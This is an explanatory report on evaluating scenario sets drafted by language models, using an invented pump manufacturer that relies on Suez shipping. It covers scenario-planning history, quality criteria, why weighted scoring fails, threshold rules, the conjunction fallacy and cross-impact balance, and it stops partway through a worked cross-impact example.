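# Judging AI-generated scenarios by diversity, plausibility and usefulness for decisions

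## What scenarios are for, and why accuracy cannot grade them

Scenario planning is a way of preparing for a future that nobody can predict well. Planners write several different accounts of how events might go, and an organisation works out what it would do in each. The practice took shape in the 1960s, and the oil company Shell made it famous in the 1970s. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, now draft scenarios, along with events for wargames and emergency plans. *A Faster Way to Build Scenarios That Yield Strategic Insight*, by Ramirez, Lang and colleagues, estimates that such tools cut the time needed to produce scenario narratives and videos by 50% at Fazer, a Finnish food company, and by 40% at Unum, a British insurer. Someone still has to judge whether the scenarios are any good, and waiting to see whether they come true is mostly not a workable test.

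### A manufacturer with one shipping route

An invented company makes water pumps in Germany, using motors that come from Asia by container ship through the Suez Canal. The factory uses 1,000 motors a day, a ship brings 7,000 each week, and the warehouse keeps a reserve of 20,000, enough for 20 days without a delivery. Management has to decide whether that reserve is big enough. Real firms face the same decision. Occhino (2026) reported in *The Iran war has companies stockpiling like the Pentagon* that the Swiss packaging maker SIG built €80 million of extra inventory in the first half of the year, and that 81% of businesses in one survey were stockpiling or about to.

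A *scenario* describes how the present could develop into one particular future, and its writers offer it as possible, not as a prediction. A *driver* is a factor whose different values distinguish one scenario from another. Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi (2026), in *Polyscene*, built a program that generates scenarios from a formal model of a subject, and one of their case studies is a manufacturer much like this one. They use three drivers: whether the route is closed, whether the shipping companies have diverted their vessels, and whether the manufacturer has stopped production. Three yes-or-no drivers allow eight combinations. The pump maker might pick these three:

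| Scenario | Canal closed | Ships diverted | Factory stopped | What happens to the reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short blockage | yes | no | no | Ships wait 6 days; it falls to 14,000 |
| Long way round | no | yes | no | Attacks push ships round Africa, 12 days longer; it falls to 8,000 |
| Wait, then divert | yes | yes | yes | Ships wait in port 10 days, then sail round Africa; it runs out and the factory stands still for 2 days |

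The three together form a *scenario set*, the group of scenarios that a decision-maker receives and judges as a whole. In *Defining scenario*, Spaniol and Rowland (2019) counted the words in 77 published definitions and found more agreement than futures researchers suggest when they complain, as they have for decades, that nobody agrees on what a scenario is. Most definitions describe a possible, internally consistent story about the future that is set in conditions outside the user's control and belongs to a set of alternatives. Three scenarios with the same story are worth about as much as one, so it is a little odd that words for difference between scenarios ("alternative", "different", "range") were the rarest group, with 23 of the 378 uses they analysed.

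People who run emergency exercises use the word more narrowly. In the *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2020), the US guidance for such exercises, a scenario is the simulated sequence of events that drives what the players discuss or do. Organisers present it through *injects*, which are events or messages introduced during a wargame or exercise that the players must respond to. A *Master Scenario Events List (MSEL) Inject Form* from Massachusetts has fields for the time, who delivers the inject, who receives it, the text, and the action that the organisers expect. For the pump maker, the form might list a 09:40 message from the shipping company to the purchasing manager: "Your vessel will sail round Africa and arrive 12 days late." The organisers would expect the manager to compare the new date with the reserve. If the players miss a key action, the organisers can send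 a "contingency inject" to give them another chance to take it.

A *contingency plan* is a prepared response to a possible event, with the sign that triggers it, the actions and the resources. The *Contingency planning guide* (2012), which the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies (IFRC) publishes for its national societies, reduces planning to three questions: what is going to happen, what the organisation will do about it, and what it can do ahead of time. Planners use scenarios to answer the first question, and then to work out the scale of the response and the resources. A contingency plan needs a specific scenario, while a general disaster-response plan does not. The IFRC repeats this distinction in *How to conduct a contingency planning process* (2021). The pump maker's plan for the third scenario could be quite short. If the canal stays closed for three days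 (trigger), the purchasing manager orders 5,000 motors by air (action), from a budget that the board has already approved (resources).

### Forecasts can be scored

A forecaster, by contrast, gives a probability that anyone can check later. She might say there is a 20% chance that the canal will close for more than five days before the end of next year. Once the year is over, her answer can be graded, usually with the Brier score. This is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Her 20% scores 0.04 if no such closure happens and 0.64 if one does. Scores are averaged over many questions, and lower is better. Someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

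Language models can take the same test. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) reports a forecasting tournament about business ventures, with forecasts made before the outcomes existed. But models can also write out connected chains of events, as *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) points out, whereas forecasters and prediction markets put a probability on each question they are given. Readers can use those chains to see which actions lead to better outcomes. The Brier score applies to the chains only if their branches have probabilities.

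### How Shell used scenarios

Shell turned to scenarios because its forecasts were inadequate. In 1965 the company introduced a computer-driven planning system that forecast six years ahead. *Living in the Futures* (Wilkinson and Kupers, 2013) reports that executives shut it down in the early 1970s, after realizing that many of their commitments ran well beyond six years and that the system got a lot wrong even within that period. Meanwhile, a small team under Ted Newland and Pierre Wack had begun to write alternative futures.

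In *Scenarios*, Wack (1985) admits that Shell's top managers could not use the planning team's four early scenarios from 1971, although they covered a wide range and were internally consistent. So the team studied what each oil-producing country wanted. Saudi Arabia would soon earn more than it could usefully spend, and Iran's reserves would start to shrink. Both had good reason to pump less and charge more, whatever the oil companies had planned. In September 1972 the team presented six scenarios in two families. In the A family, an oil supply disruption arrived in 1975. In the B family, enough energy was somehow found. By 1973, before the oil embargo began that October, the planners regarded the disruption as certain and left open only its date, its size and how everyone would react.

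Scenario planners like to tell this success story, but it calls for some caution. Wack was describing his own work, and he reported that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on the 1972 scenarios in the months after they saw them. The management magazine strategy+business credits the energy-crisis scenarios with helping Shell to prosper more than its rivals, but adds that the company often seemed to ignore its scenarios' warnings. It lists costly failed investments in the 1970s and 1980s that the scenarios might have helped Shell avoid.

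### Four reasons why accuracy fails as a grade

The pump maker's set holds three scenarios, but only one future occurs, and if the canal stays open and safe all year, none of the three happens. We learn almost nothing about the set's quality from that, just as we learn almost nothing about an insurance policy from a house that didn't burn down. A forecaster can answer hundreds of questions so that luck averages out, but a set written for one decision is tested only once. Counting the scenarios that come true would also favour a planner who writes fifty over one who writes three, even though fifty are too many for a manager to use. Looking back can still be instructive. Abdelwahed and colleagues gave their program the situation on 1 January 2021, and its Suez set contained both the blockage of March 2021 and the diversions from the Red Sea that began in December 2023, though not the factory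 stoppages of January 2024. They present this as an illustration and not as a standalone test, which seems right, because they built the model after the events.

Scenarios are not offered as predictions, and some useful ones are deliberately far-fetched. Shell's 1972 set included one, which the planners called "three miracles", that described what would have to go right for oil to stay plentiful. Shell's exploration staff gave each oil province a 30% chance of yielding the reserves needed to meet 1985 demand, but all of them had to succeed at once. (For just three provinces with independent chances, that would be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or under 3%.) Producing countries also had to be happy to drain their fields for the benefit of their customers, and nothing could go wrong anywhere, because there would be no spare capacity. Pierre Wack, one of the planners, thought the scenario's improbability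 forced managers to see how disruptive the coming change would be, even though it would have ranked last if graded on accuracy.

Some scenario planners do make predictions. Wilkinson and Kupers note that the American branch of the practice attached likelihoods to outcomes, while Newland and Wack insisted on plausibility instead. Evaluators can score a scenario's probability when it has one. Shell still describes its scenarios as explorations of how the world could evolve under different sets of assumptions.

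A detailed story is almost sure to be false in some part. Suppose a scenario has ten steps, and each has a 0.8 chance of happening given the steps before it. The chance that the whole story comes true is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 0.11. Even at 0.9 a step, it is only 0.35. Every added detail lowers the chance, so a planner graded on accuracy would write only "something disrupts shipping", which doesn't help anyone decide how many motors to buy. The A family shows how little a wrong detail can matter. It tied the disruption to the renegotiation of a price agreement in 1975, but the actual crisis came about two years earlier, with an embargo. A strict grader would have to fail it. Grading each step separately would treat the scenario as ten small forecasts and ignore how each step leads to the next, which is what made them a scenario.

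Acting on a scenario may prevent it. If the pump maker reads "Wait, then divert" and raises its reserve to 25,000 motors, a 22-day delay leaves 3,000 in the warehouse and the factory never stops. The scenario has turned out false because the company used it. How much this matters depends on what the reader controls. The company can prevent its own stoppage but has no influence over the canal. Governments can influence more. In 1972 Shell decided to warn the governments of the main oil-consuming countries about the crisis it expected. If they had cut consumption in time, the crisis might have been milder and the scenarios would have looked alarmist. But Shell's planners concluded that governments would react only after the crisis had happened.

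### What can still be checked

Sellers of bad scenarios will use "It was never meant as a prediction" as a convenient excuse, but scenarios can be judged on more than accuracy. In *Predicting, deciding, learning*, Hulme and Dessai (2008) examined the climate scenarios published for the United Kingdom between 1991 and 2002 and distinguished three tests of success: whether the future turned out as envisaged, whether good decisions followed, and whether people learned from the scenarios. The four reasons above count against the first test but not the other two.

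Readers can also check much of a scenario on the day it is written. Suppose a language model drafts "Long way round" and ends it with the pump factory idle for a week. If ships arrive 12 days late, the factory uses 12,000 motors from its reserve of 20,000, so it keeps running and the ending is wrong. They can check facts about the present and the past too, such as whether the supplier ships through Suez.

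When a scenario is part of a game, the game's rules determine what can happen. Abdelwahed and colleagues write such rules into their program. In their simplified version of Shell's exercise, an embargo can last only while the oil producers act together, so the program rejects any story in which the producers split and the embargo continues. Causal claims are harder to check. A reviewer can compare the claim that attacks near the canal will make shipping companies divert with what happened in the Red Sea in 2023, but many claims have only one or two precedents, or none. At Unum, according to Ramirez and colleagues, staff treated the model's output as raw material and went back to the original documents, and Fazer asked outside experts to review its drafts. A scenario can pass all these checks and still be dull or irrelevant, so a judge also needs criteria for quality.

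### How language models write

A language model learns from a large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. To write, it gives a probability to every possible next token, a program draws one at random according to those probabilities, and the process repeats with the longer text. This random drawing, called *sampling*, is why the same request can produce a different scenario each time.

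A setting called *temperature* controls how often the program draws less likely words. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. For example, a model completing "The canal closed because of a…" might give "grounding" a probability of 0.6, "missile" 0.3 and "strike" 0.1. At T = 1 these stay the same. At T = 0.5 they become roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, so strikes nearly vanish from the scenarios. At T = 2 they become about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. When T is close to zero, the program picks "grounding" almost every time.

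After this initial training, developers usually train the model further on human preferences. People compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one, and the training makes answers like those more probable. This *post-training* makes a model far more useful as an assistant, but it can also concentrate the probability on a few safe, typical answers, which makes it harder to get a varied set.

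An *embedding* is a list of numbers, often hundreds or thousands, that a model produces from a text. Texts with similar meanings get lists that point in similar directions. Closeness is usually measured by the cosine of the angle between two lists, which is 1 if they point the same way and near 0 if the texts have little to do with each other. With embeddings, a program can compare thousands of scenarios in seconds. But the comparison covers everything in the text, including the setting and style, so "Short blockage" and "Wait, then divert" may score as similar even though the factory stops in only one of them.

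## Choosing the criteria and the pass rule before reading any output

The judge chooses the criteria, and how well a scenario must meet them to pass, before anyone reads a draft. Otherwise it is easy to like a well-written scenario and find the reasons afterwards. Futures researchers have proposed many criteria, but Kosow (2015), in *New outlooks in traceability and consistency of integrated scenarios*, notes that there is no consensus on the lists and that their terms are often only weakly defined.

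### Who proposed which criteria

In the late 1990s, the scenario consultant Ian Wilson drew up an often-repeated list of five criteria for scenarios. A scenario should be plausible, internally consistent and relevant to the decision, and it should challenge what the organisation takes for granted. The fifth criterion, differentiation, requires the scenarios to differ in structure and not just in detail. Mietzner and Reger (2005), in *Advantages and disadvantages of scenario approaches for strategic foresight*, give the purpose of scenarios as minimising surprises and broadening managers' thinking. The challenge and differentiation criteria follow from that purpose.

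Paul Schoemaker's 1995 list also includes relevance, consistency and difference, along with a requirement that a scenario describe conditions that could last for some time. The pump maker's "Short blockage" would fail that test, but this seems a poor reason to drop it, since firms keep a reserve for short interruptions. Kees van der Heijden, who had run scenario planning at Shell, asked for plausibility, consistency, relevance and an original perspective, and thought a set should contain two to four scenarios. Amer, Daim and Jetter reviewed the field in 2013 and found plausibility and consistency in most of the lists they compared.

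Kosow uses two criteria, consistency and traceability. Consistency is a substitute for empirical testing, which isn't possible for scenarios. It is necessary for plausibility but not sufficient, since a scenario in which ships sail around Africa without any delay may contain no contradiction. Traceability means that an outsider can follow what went into a scenario and how its writers put it together. It matters most to readers who took no part in the writing, which includes almost everyone who receives scenarios from a language model. For them, a traceable account would include the prompt, the documents supplied, the model's version and the number of drafts discarded.

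Two recent papers turn such lists into tools for judging scenarios. In *Measuring the Quality of Scenarios Generated using the Simple Scenarios Technique*, Önkal and Dhami (2025) judged migration scenarios on completeness, plausibility, relevance, coherence and transparency. The Simple Scenarios technique is a quick method that defence and security analysts often use. In *The Scenario Quality Assessment Method*, Curnin, Brooks and Brooks (2025) used criteria from the foresight literature to build a method for judging crisis-management scenarios. Before using it on their own data, they had scholars and practitioners test it to measure inter-rater agreement (how far independent judges give the same item the same score). They present creativity as their addition to the theory, though it is close to van der Heijden's "original perspective". Agreement among raters is worth having, but it doesn't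 show that a scenario is useful.

| Criterion | Question for the judge | Who asks for it | Applies to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | Could this happen, given what is known? | Wilson, van der Heijden, Önkal and Dhami | One scenario |
| Internal consistency (coherence) | Can all the parts be true together? | Wilson, Schoemaker, van der Heijden, Kosow, Önkal and Dhami | One scenario |
| Relevance | Does it bear on the decision? | Wilson, Schoemaker, van der Heijden, Önkal and Dhami | One scenario |
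| Challenge (originality, creativity) | Does it upset something the readers take for granted? | Wilson, van der Heijden, Curnin and colleagues | One scenario |
| Traceability (transparency) | Can an outsider follow how it came about? | Kosow, Önkal and Dhami | One scenario |
| Completeness | Does it contain everything that matters? | Önkal and Dhami | One scenario |
| Durability | Could this state of affairs last? | Schoemaker | One scenario |
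| Diversity (differentiation) | Do the scenarios differ in ways that matter? | Wilson, Schoemaker, Spaniol and Rowland | The set only |
| Manageable number | Can the readers use this many? | Van der Heijden | The set only |

Most of the criteria apply to one scenario at a time, so a judge could score every scenario highly and still approve a set of three that all tell the same story. A reader can see that a scenario is relevant because it is about shipping motors, but can't tell from reading alone whether it improves the choice of reserve (its decision usefulness).

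### What 213 Covid-19 scenarios looked like

Many organisations wrote scenarios in a hurry during the pandemic. For *The value of mass-produced COVID-19 scenarios*, Crawford and Wright (2022) searched between May and September 2020, largely in English, and found 213 scenarios in 43 publications. Two raters, who knew scenario planning but not the hypotheses, coded each scenario on 11 points and then met until they agreed on every code. Four points covered the process, such as who wrote the scenario and whether the writers later revised it. The other seven covered the content, including its complexity and any implications for action.

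Authors wrote 77% of the scenarios without input from the people the scenarios were about, and 65.7% of the scenarios addressed a general audience. The raters coded 83.1% as low in complexity, meaning a single paragraph, some bullet points or a trend with little story. Decision-makers contributed to only 25 scenarios, from five publications. Publications most often contained three scenarios, typically a worst case, a best case and a neutral one. Most scenarios (62.9%) explored possible futures without regard to which ones the authors wanted, which Crawford and Wright count as a mark of quality.

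Crawford and Wright found implications for action in 16 publications and misleadingly call this 7.5% of the dataset. That percentage is based on the 213 scenarios, not the 43 publications. The share of publications is 37%, which is still a minority but much less damning.

Publishing more scenarios did not make them more focused. The Economist Intelligence Unit published 48, the most in any one publication, and their most frequent words included "countries", "global", "economy" and "oil", while frequent words in the scenarios that decision-makers had helped to write included "port", "container", "students" and "patients". Another publication gave American universities 15 scenarios for the autumn term, and many of them overlapped. Crawford and Wright warn that a set this large can lose the differences between scenarios that make it challenging.

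The study can't show that the scenarios failed, because the researchers had no way to find out what readers did with them. The researchers use "quality" to mean agreement with what the literature recommends. The raters talked until they agreed, so the codes don't show how much they would have agreed without discussion.

People wrote these scenarios, and a language model can produce the same volume with even less effort. A model can also easily meet many of Crawford and Wright's content criteria. It will write four pages instead of a paragraph, connect a dozen drivers, and finish with implications for action whenever the prompt asks for them. A judge who only checks that implications are present will pass "companies should diversify their suppliers", even though the pump maker needs to know whether to order another 5,000 motors.

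### Matching the criteria to the job

*Plausibility indications in future scenarios* (Wiek, Keeler and colleagues, 2013) points out that evaluators can define quality by what the scenarios are for. The pump maker might ask a model for a strategy set, injects and a contingency plan, and a single scoring form would suit at most one of them.

A strategy set supports a choice under deep uncertainty, where van der Heijden says scenario thinking helps most (*Scenarios strategy and strategy process*). Management wants to know whether 20,000 motors is a sensible reserve across quite different futures. So once the scenarios are believable, diversity, challenge and relevance to that choice matter most. Fine details matter less, such as the name of the ship that blocks the canal, which makes no difference to the warehouse.

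An inject has to work at one moment in one exercise. A 09:40 message that a vessel will arrive 12 days late fails if the players heard at 09:00 that it had already docked in Hamburg. It also fails if the purchasing manager can't do anything about the delay, because then it doesn't prompt the action the organisers want to observe. Diversity matters across the whole list of events but means little for a single message. Challenge needs to suit the players, since a message that overwhelms them in the first ten minutes wastes the rest of the morning.

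Completeness and consistency matter most in a contingency plan, and originality hardly matters. The plan has to include its trigger, actions and resources, and its numbers have to be consistent with each other. In "Wait, then divert", ships arrive 22 days late and the reserve lasts 20 days, so the factory runs 2,000 motors short. An air shipment of 5,000 motors covers the shortage if it arrives within 20 days of the missed delivery. A plan that orders only 1,000 by air may read just as well, but the factory would still stop for a day.

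### Where the criteria conflict

It is tricky to write a scenario that provokes readers and stays plausible, as *Foresight Forensics*, published by the Institute for the Future (IFTF), a research organisation in California, acknowledges. It also suggests a good question for catching timid scenarios: was the future "essentially a version of the present, but with niftier gadgets"?

The conflict gets worse if judges take "plausible" to mean "probable". In *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025) asked participants in an experiment for a low and a high extreme value for outcomes such as deaths from coronavirus in the United Kingdom. One group was asked for extremes that were still "probable", another for "plausible" ones, and a third for "surprising" ones. The plausible values did not differ significantly from the probable ones,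 while the surprising values were more extreme. A follow-up analysis found that participants understood "probable" and "plausible" in much the same way.

These people were producing values, not judging someone else's scenario, but a reviewer with the same habit would fail the scenarios that were meant to challenge. Asking people to justify extremes may not help either. A note in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Scenario Planning* (1995) reports Schoemaker's finding that people who had to give reasons for extreme outcomes sometimes narrowed their range because they didn't believe their own reasons. It is safer to ask the reviewer which step could not happen and why, and to pass the scenario if she can't name one.

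Detail also limits breadth, because readers have limited time. A manager who will read 6,000 words can have three scenarios of 2,000 words or twelve of 500. The longer scenarios show how one event leads to the next, so a checker can test those links, but the shorter ones cover more futures. Crawford and Wright treat complexity as a sign of quality, yet recommend spreading the driving forces over several scenarios instead of packing them into one or two very complex ones. They report that most of the literature recommends no more than six scenarios. For the pump maker, three or four of moderate length would probably be enough.

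### Why a weighted average goes wrong

One way to combine scores is to give each criterion a weight and add up the weighted scores. Suppose the pump maker receives three sets and a judge scores them from 1 to 5. Set A contains three elegant stories about short blockages, caused by a grounded ship, a strike and a sandstorm, in which vessels wait at most six days. Set B is the plainly written set from the start of this report. Set C contains three very different stories, but all depend on ships sailing round Africa without losing a day.

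| | Plausibility | Consistency | Clarity | Detail | Diversity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 4.2 |
| Set B | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 3.8 |
| Set C | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4.0 |

With equal weights, Set A wins because its good prose makes up for leaving out the long diversion. A manager who relied on it could reasonably cut the reserve to 10,000 motors, because a six-day delay would still leave 4,000. If attacks then sent the ships round Africa and the motors arrived 12 days late, the factory would stand still for two days.

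Raising the weight on diversity doesn't fix the method. If that weight is *w* and the other four criteria share the rest equally, Set A scores 5 − 4*w*, Set B 3.5 + 1.5*w*, and Set C 3.75 + 1.25*w*. Above a weight of about 24%, Set C, whose stories are impossible, overtakes Set A. Set B, the only one the company should use, never comes first at any weight below 100%. A much heavier weight on plausibility would lower Set C's score, but it would also help Set A. The method fails because it adds the scores together, so a high score on one criterion can always offset a low score on another.

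Human-written scenarios suggest which high scores will offset low ones in an average. In *Scenario generation and scenario quality using the cone of plausibility*, Dhami, Wicke and Önkal (2022) trained people in a method that intelligence analysts use. The participants then wrote scenarios for the six months after an imagined Turkish ban on Syrian refugees entering the country. Their scenarios were significantly more likely to be of high quality on coherence than on completeness, relevance, plausibility or transparency. Language models are trained to write fluently, so high coherence scores may well inflate their averages even more.

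### Thresholds first, then comparison

A better rule has two stages. First, the judge rejects any scenario that fails on plausibility or internal consistency, however well it does on other criteria. Then the judge compares the sets on diversity and usefulness, counting only the scenarios that passed. Under this rule, none of Set C's scenarios pass, and Set B beats Set A.

Plausibility and consistency come first because a model that ignores geography and arithmetic can produce endless variety, and a measure of diversity would reward it. They also suit a threshold because more is not always better. Wiek and colleagues write of "sufficient plausibility", and once a scenario is plausible enough, extra credit for plausibility would only push the set towards what people already expect. Clarity and detail also need minimums, but only high enough that the manager can understand the scenario and the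 checker has something to check.

Climate researchers already screen in this way. The IAM Consortium, a network of groups that model the climate, energy and the economy together, publishes criteria that compare scenarios with historical data. Each scenario is marked "ok", "failed" or, if it lacks the variable being checked, "insufficient reporting". The third verdict is worth copying, because a scenario that omits how long the ships are delayed has neither passed nor failed the arithmetic check. For the next five years, an earlier version of the criteria instead flags a feasibility concern when a scenario strays far from announced projects. The pump maker could likewise fail a scenario that contradicts the past and only query one that departs from current plans.

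Judges may also agree more easily on pass-or-fail questions than on ratings along a scale. *Development of a Simulation Scenario Evaluation Tool (SSET)* describes a survey of experts on simulation exercises, with 38 responses in its first round. The experts largely agreed on which components to include, but much less on how to score them. Kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.44 to 1.0 for including each of six components, and from 0 to 0.49 for the rating scale and the descriptions attached to its points. This is a reason to distrust small differences between average ratings, though it doesn't prove that the experts would agree on a pass mark.

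Some planners prefer to balance the criteria. *Quality Key Figures for Developing Future Scenarios* proposes measuring normal distribution, consistency and differentiability, and repeatedly adjusting the selection to reach the best compromise among them. An engineering company used the method in eight workshops with its managing directors. Balancing is reasonable while planners are still building a set and can repair it. A judge comparing finished sets can't repair them, and a compromise might let some inconsistency through in exchange for more difference between scenarios.

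Thresholds can also exclude good scenarios. If a reviewer wrongly fails a good scenario 10% of the time on each of the two tests, and the errors are independent, only 81% of good scenarios (0.9 × 0.9) pass both. Unusual scenarios are probably overrepresented among those wrongly failed. A second reviewer should therefore confirm every failure, with the reason in writing.

### Equal budgets, and a rule fixed in advance

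A comparison between people and a model should allow both the same number of attempts and the same editing. Suppose one draft in five is good, whoever writes it. A planner who submits one draft has a 20% chance of submitting a good one. If someone runs the model ten times, the chance of at least one good draft is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, and a careful editor will find it. The model then looks far better than the planner, but only because of the extra attempts and the editor.

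Requiring an equal number of drafts can be unfair to the human writers. The people in Dhami and colleagues' study produced three scenarios on average, and their earlier scenarios were more likely than their later ones to be of high quality on relevance and transparency. Requiring ten from each side would probably lower the human average. Equal working time is usually fairer, provided the model's side counts the hours spent on prompting, selecting and editing. Both sides should also get the same background documents and the same limits on length and number. Otherwise the judges may be rewarding better information or a longer text.

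The rule has to be in writing before anyone reads the output. In the example above, moving the weight on diversity from 20% to 25% changed the winner from Set A to Set C, and nobody could call either weight unreasonable. Someone who already has a favourite can nearly always find a defensible rule that picks it. The two-stage rule leaves less room for this, but a judge can still shift the threshold or decide late what counts as useful. For its strategy set, the pump maker might write down:

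1. The decision is whether to change the reserve of 20,000 motors.
2. Each side gets one working day and the same documents, and submits up to four scenarios of at most 600 words.
3. A scenario fails if one reviewer names a step that could not happen, or two statements that cannot both be true, and a second reviewer agrees.
4. If a fact needed for the check is missing, the writers get one chance to supply it.
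5. Failed scenarios drop out without replacement, and a set with fewer than two left is out.
6. Among the remaining sets, the one that most improves the choice of reserve wins. Diversity decides a tie.

The sixth line puts usefulness ahead of diversity because the company wants to see different futures only to choose a better reserve. A team scanning for threats it has never considered might reverse the order. It's sensible to try the rule on a few old scenarios first, since the wording will almost certainly be unclear somewhere. If a flaw appears after the real judging has begun, the company can still change the rule, but it must then judge every set again.

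## Checking plausibility and internal consistency

A scenario is plausible if it could happen given what is known, even if it is not probable. The pump maker's "Wait, then divert" scenario could have only a 1% chance of coming true next year and still be plausible, because ships can wait in port for ten days and then sail round Africa.

People tend to confuse plausibility with probability. Derbyshire and colleagues report that their participants gave much the same extremes for "plausible" as for "probable". They suggest that people judge both in much the same way, by comparing a story with what they already know and what has happened before. A six-day blockage of the Suez Canal therefore seems plausible, because one happened in 2021. A closure lasting years seems absurd, although war kept the canal shut from 1967 to 1975. Asking the reviewer to name the step that makes a long closure impossible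 helps, because she has to look for one and won't find it.

### Why added detail feels convincing

"A tanker runs aground in a sandstorm and closes the canal for a week" cannot be more probable than "the canal closes for a week", because every case of the first is also a case of the second. The longer version still tends to feel more likely, a mistake that Tversky and Kahneman (1983) called the conjunction fallacy in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*. In their best-known test, 142 students read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared about social justice, and 85% judged "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" more probable than "bank teller".

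Two of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments used scenarios. In July 1982 they questioned 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and the other estimated the probability of both that suspension and a Russian invasion of Poland. The average estimates (geometric means) were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the suspension with the invasion, so the longer story seemed more than three times as likely. In the other experiment, with 245 students, the average estimate was 2.2% for a flood in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people and 3.1% for an equally deadly flood caused by an earthquake in California.

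Each person saw only one version, so, as the essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out, nobody could have taken the shorter statement to mean "suspension but no invasion". Some critics think that people hear "probable" as something closer to "believable", in which case they have misunderstood the question and made no error of reasoning. Tversky and Kahneman answered this with a bet whose instructions never mentioned probability. They offered students $25 if a chosen sequence of colours came up during 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. When playing for real money, 65% chose green-red-green-red-red-red over red-green-red-red-red, although the shorter sequence appears every time the longer one does.

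Added details make a scenario seem more likely largely because they seem linked. When students compared "Mr F. has had a heart attack" with "Mr F. has had a heart attack and is over 55", 58% picked the longer statement as more likely. When the age belonged to an unrelated Mr G., only 29% did. A language model can supply a cause for anything in seconds, so a draft full of causes will probably look more likely than a planner's terse notes.

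A company can test whether added detail makes a scenario seem more likely by giving the short version to some reviewers and the full version to others, and asking both groups for a probability. If the full version gets the higher average, the reviewers are responding to the storytelling. Asking reviewers for counts also helps ("in how many of 1,000 such years would the canal close for a week?"). Tversky and Kahneman found that people made this error much less often when asked about numbers of cases.

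They also warn against trusting a plan made of likely steps while overlooking the many unlikely ways it can fail. Suppose the pump maker's emergency air shipment can fail in ten independent ways, each with a 3% chance. The shipment then has about a 26% chance of failing (1 − 0.97¹⁰), even though each problem alone seems too unlikely to worry about.

Detail is still useful in scenarios. Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible. If a manager doubts that her factory could ever run out of motors, a step-by-step account of how it could happen is the right reply, but it is a bad guide to how often it will happen.

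### Should scenarios carry probabilities?

Planners have argued for half a century about whether to assign probabilities to scenarios. Millett (2009) writes in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?* that Ian Wilson's team at General Electric gave its early scenarios rough probabilities. Wilson later adopted Shell's preference for plausibility alone, and most of the profession followed.

Opponents of assigning probabilities to scenarios worry that the numbers look more precise than they are. Managers will read "60%" as a forecast and plan for that scenario alone, even though the least likely one may be the most dangerous. Teams can usually agree on a set of plausible scenarios but rarely on their probabilities, so trying to assign them can undo the agreement the exercise was meant to build. Probabilities are also supposed to cover a complete list of mutually exclusive outcomes, and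 no scenario set is complete.

Millett, by contrast, supports assigning probabilities to scenarios. He has worked on more than 100 scenario projects, most of them with a method that uses probabilities, and he managed the development of software for that method, so he isn't a neutral witness. He says that managers don't treat scenarios equally even when told to. They drift towards the ones they find most interesting, which tend to reflect the company's culture and hopes. He argues that having to state a probability makes them look at a likely scenario they would rather ignore, and explain their reasons to colleagues who may disagree. They can also revise the number when news arrives.

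Opponents of using probabilities often advise treating all the scenarios as equally likely, but that also assigns probabilities, and nearly always wrong ones. The advice makes more sense if it means preparing for every scenario, though a company that can afford only one contingency plan still has to choose. Millett would use probabilities when the team has time and is comfortable with them, and when the company trusts numbers. Ramírez and Selin (2014), in *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning*, also want planners to combine the two approaches, though they call their proposals tentative.

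Someone judging a finished set of scenarios should probably test plausibility without numbers first, then attach probabilities to broad outcomes if the decision needs them. A forecaster can estimate the probability that motors arrive more than ten days late, for whatever reason, and the company can score that estimate a year later. A probability for the whole "Wait, then divert" scenario would be tiny and unhelpful.

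### Cross-impact balance, step by step

The method Millett used at Battelle, a research institute, started with experts' probabilities for each state of each driver and adjusted them using a table of how the states affect each other. *Cross-impact balance*, which dates from 2001, uses such a table but no probabilities. It uses only addition, which answers the complaint that expert opinion is too weak a basis for complicated calculations. *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (Weimer-Jehle, 2009) sets out the procedure.

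The first step is to choose the drivers and give each a few possible states. For the pump maker, these might be attacks near the canal (rare or frequent), the ships' route (Suez or Africa) and freight rates (low or high). Next, experts judge how each state of one driver affects each state of every other driver, usually from −3 (strongly hinders) to +3 (strongly promotes). These are invented scores for the example:

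| If this holds... | Attacks rare | Attacks frequent | Route Suez | Route Africa | Rates low | Rates high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks rare | – | – | +2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Attacks frequent | – | – | −3 | +3 | −1 | +1 |
| Route Suez | 0 | 0 | – | – | +1 | −1 |
| Route Africa | 0 | 0 | – | – | −2 | +2 |
| Rates low | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| Rates high | 0 | 0 | +1 | −1 | – | – |

The +1 in the bottom row reflects an incentive to take the shorter route. When rates are high, a ship that finishes its voyage sooner can earn more.

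To test a scenario, the checker adds up each column across the three rows for its states. The scenario is consistent if every driver is in whichever of its own states has the highest total, or is tied for it. In the first scenario below, attacks are frequent, ships go round Africa and rates are high. The second is the same except that rates stay low.

| Column total | Frequent, Africa, high | Frequent, Africa, low |
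|---|---|---|
| Attacks: rare / frequent | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Route: Suez / Africa | −2 / **+2** | −3 / **+3** |
| Rates: low / high | −3 / **+3** | −3 / **+3** |
| Result | Consistent | Inconsistent |

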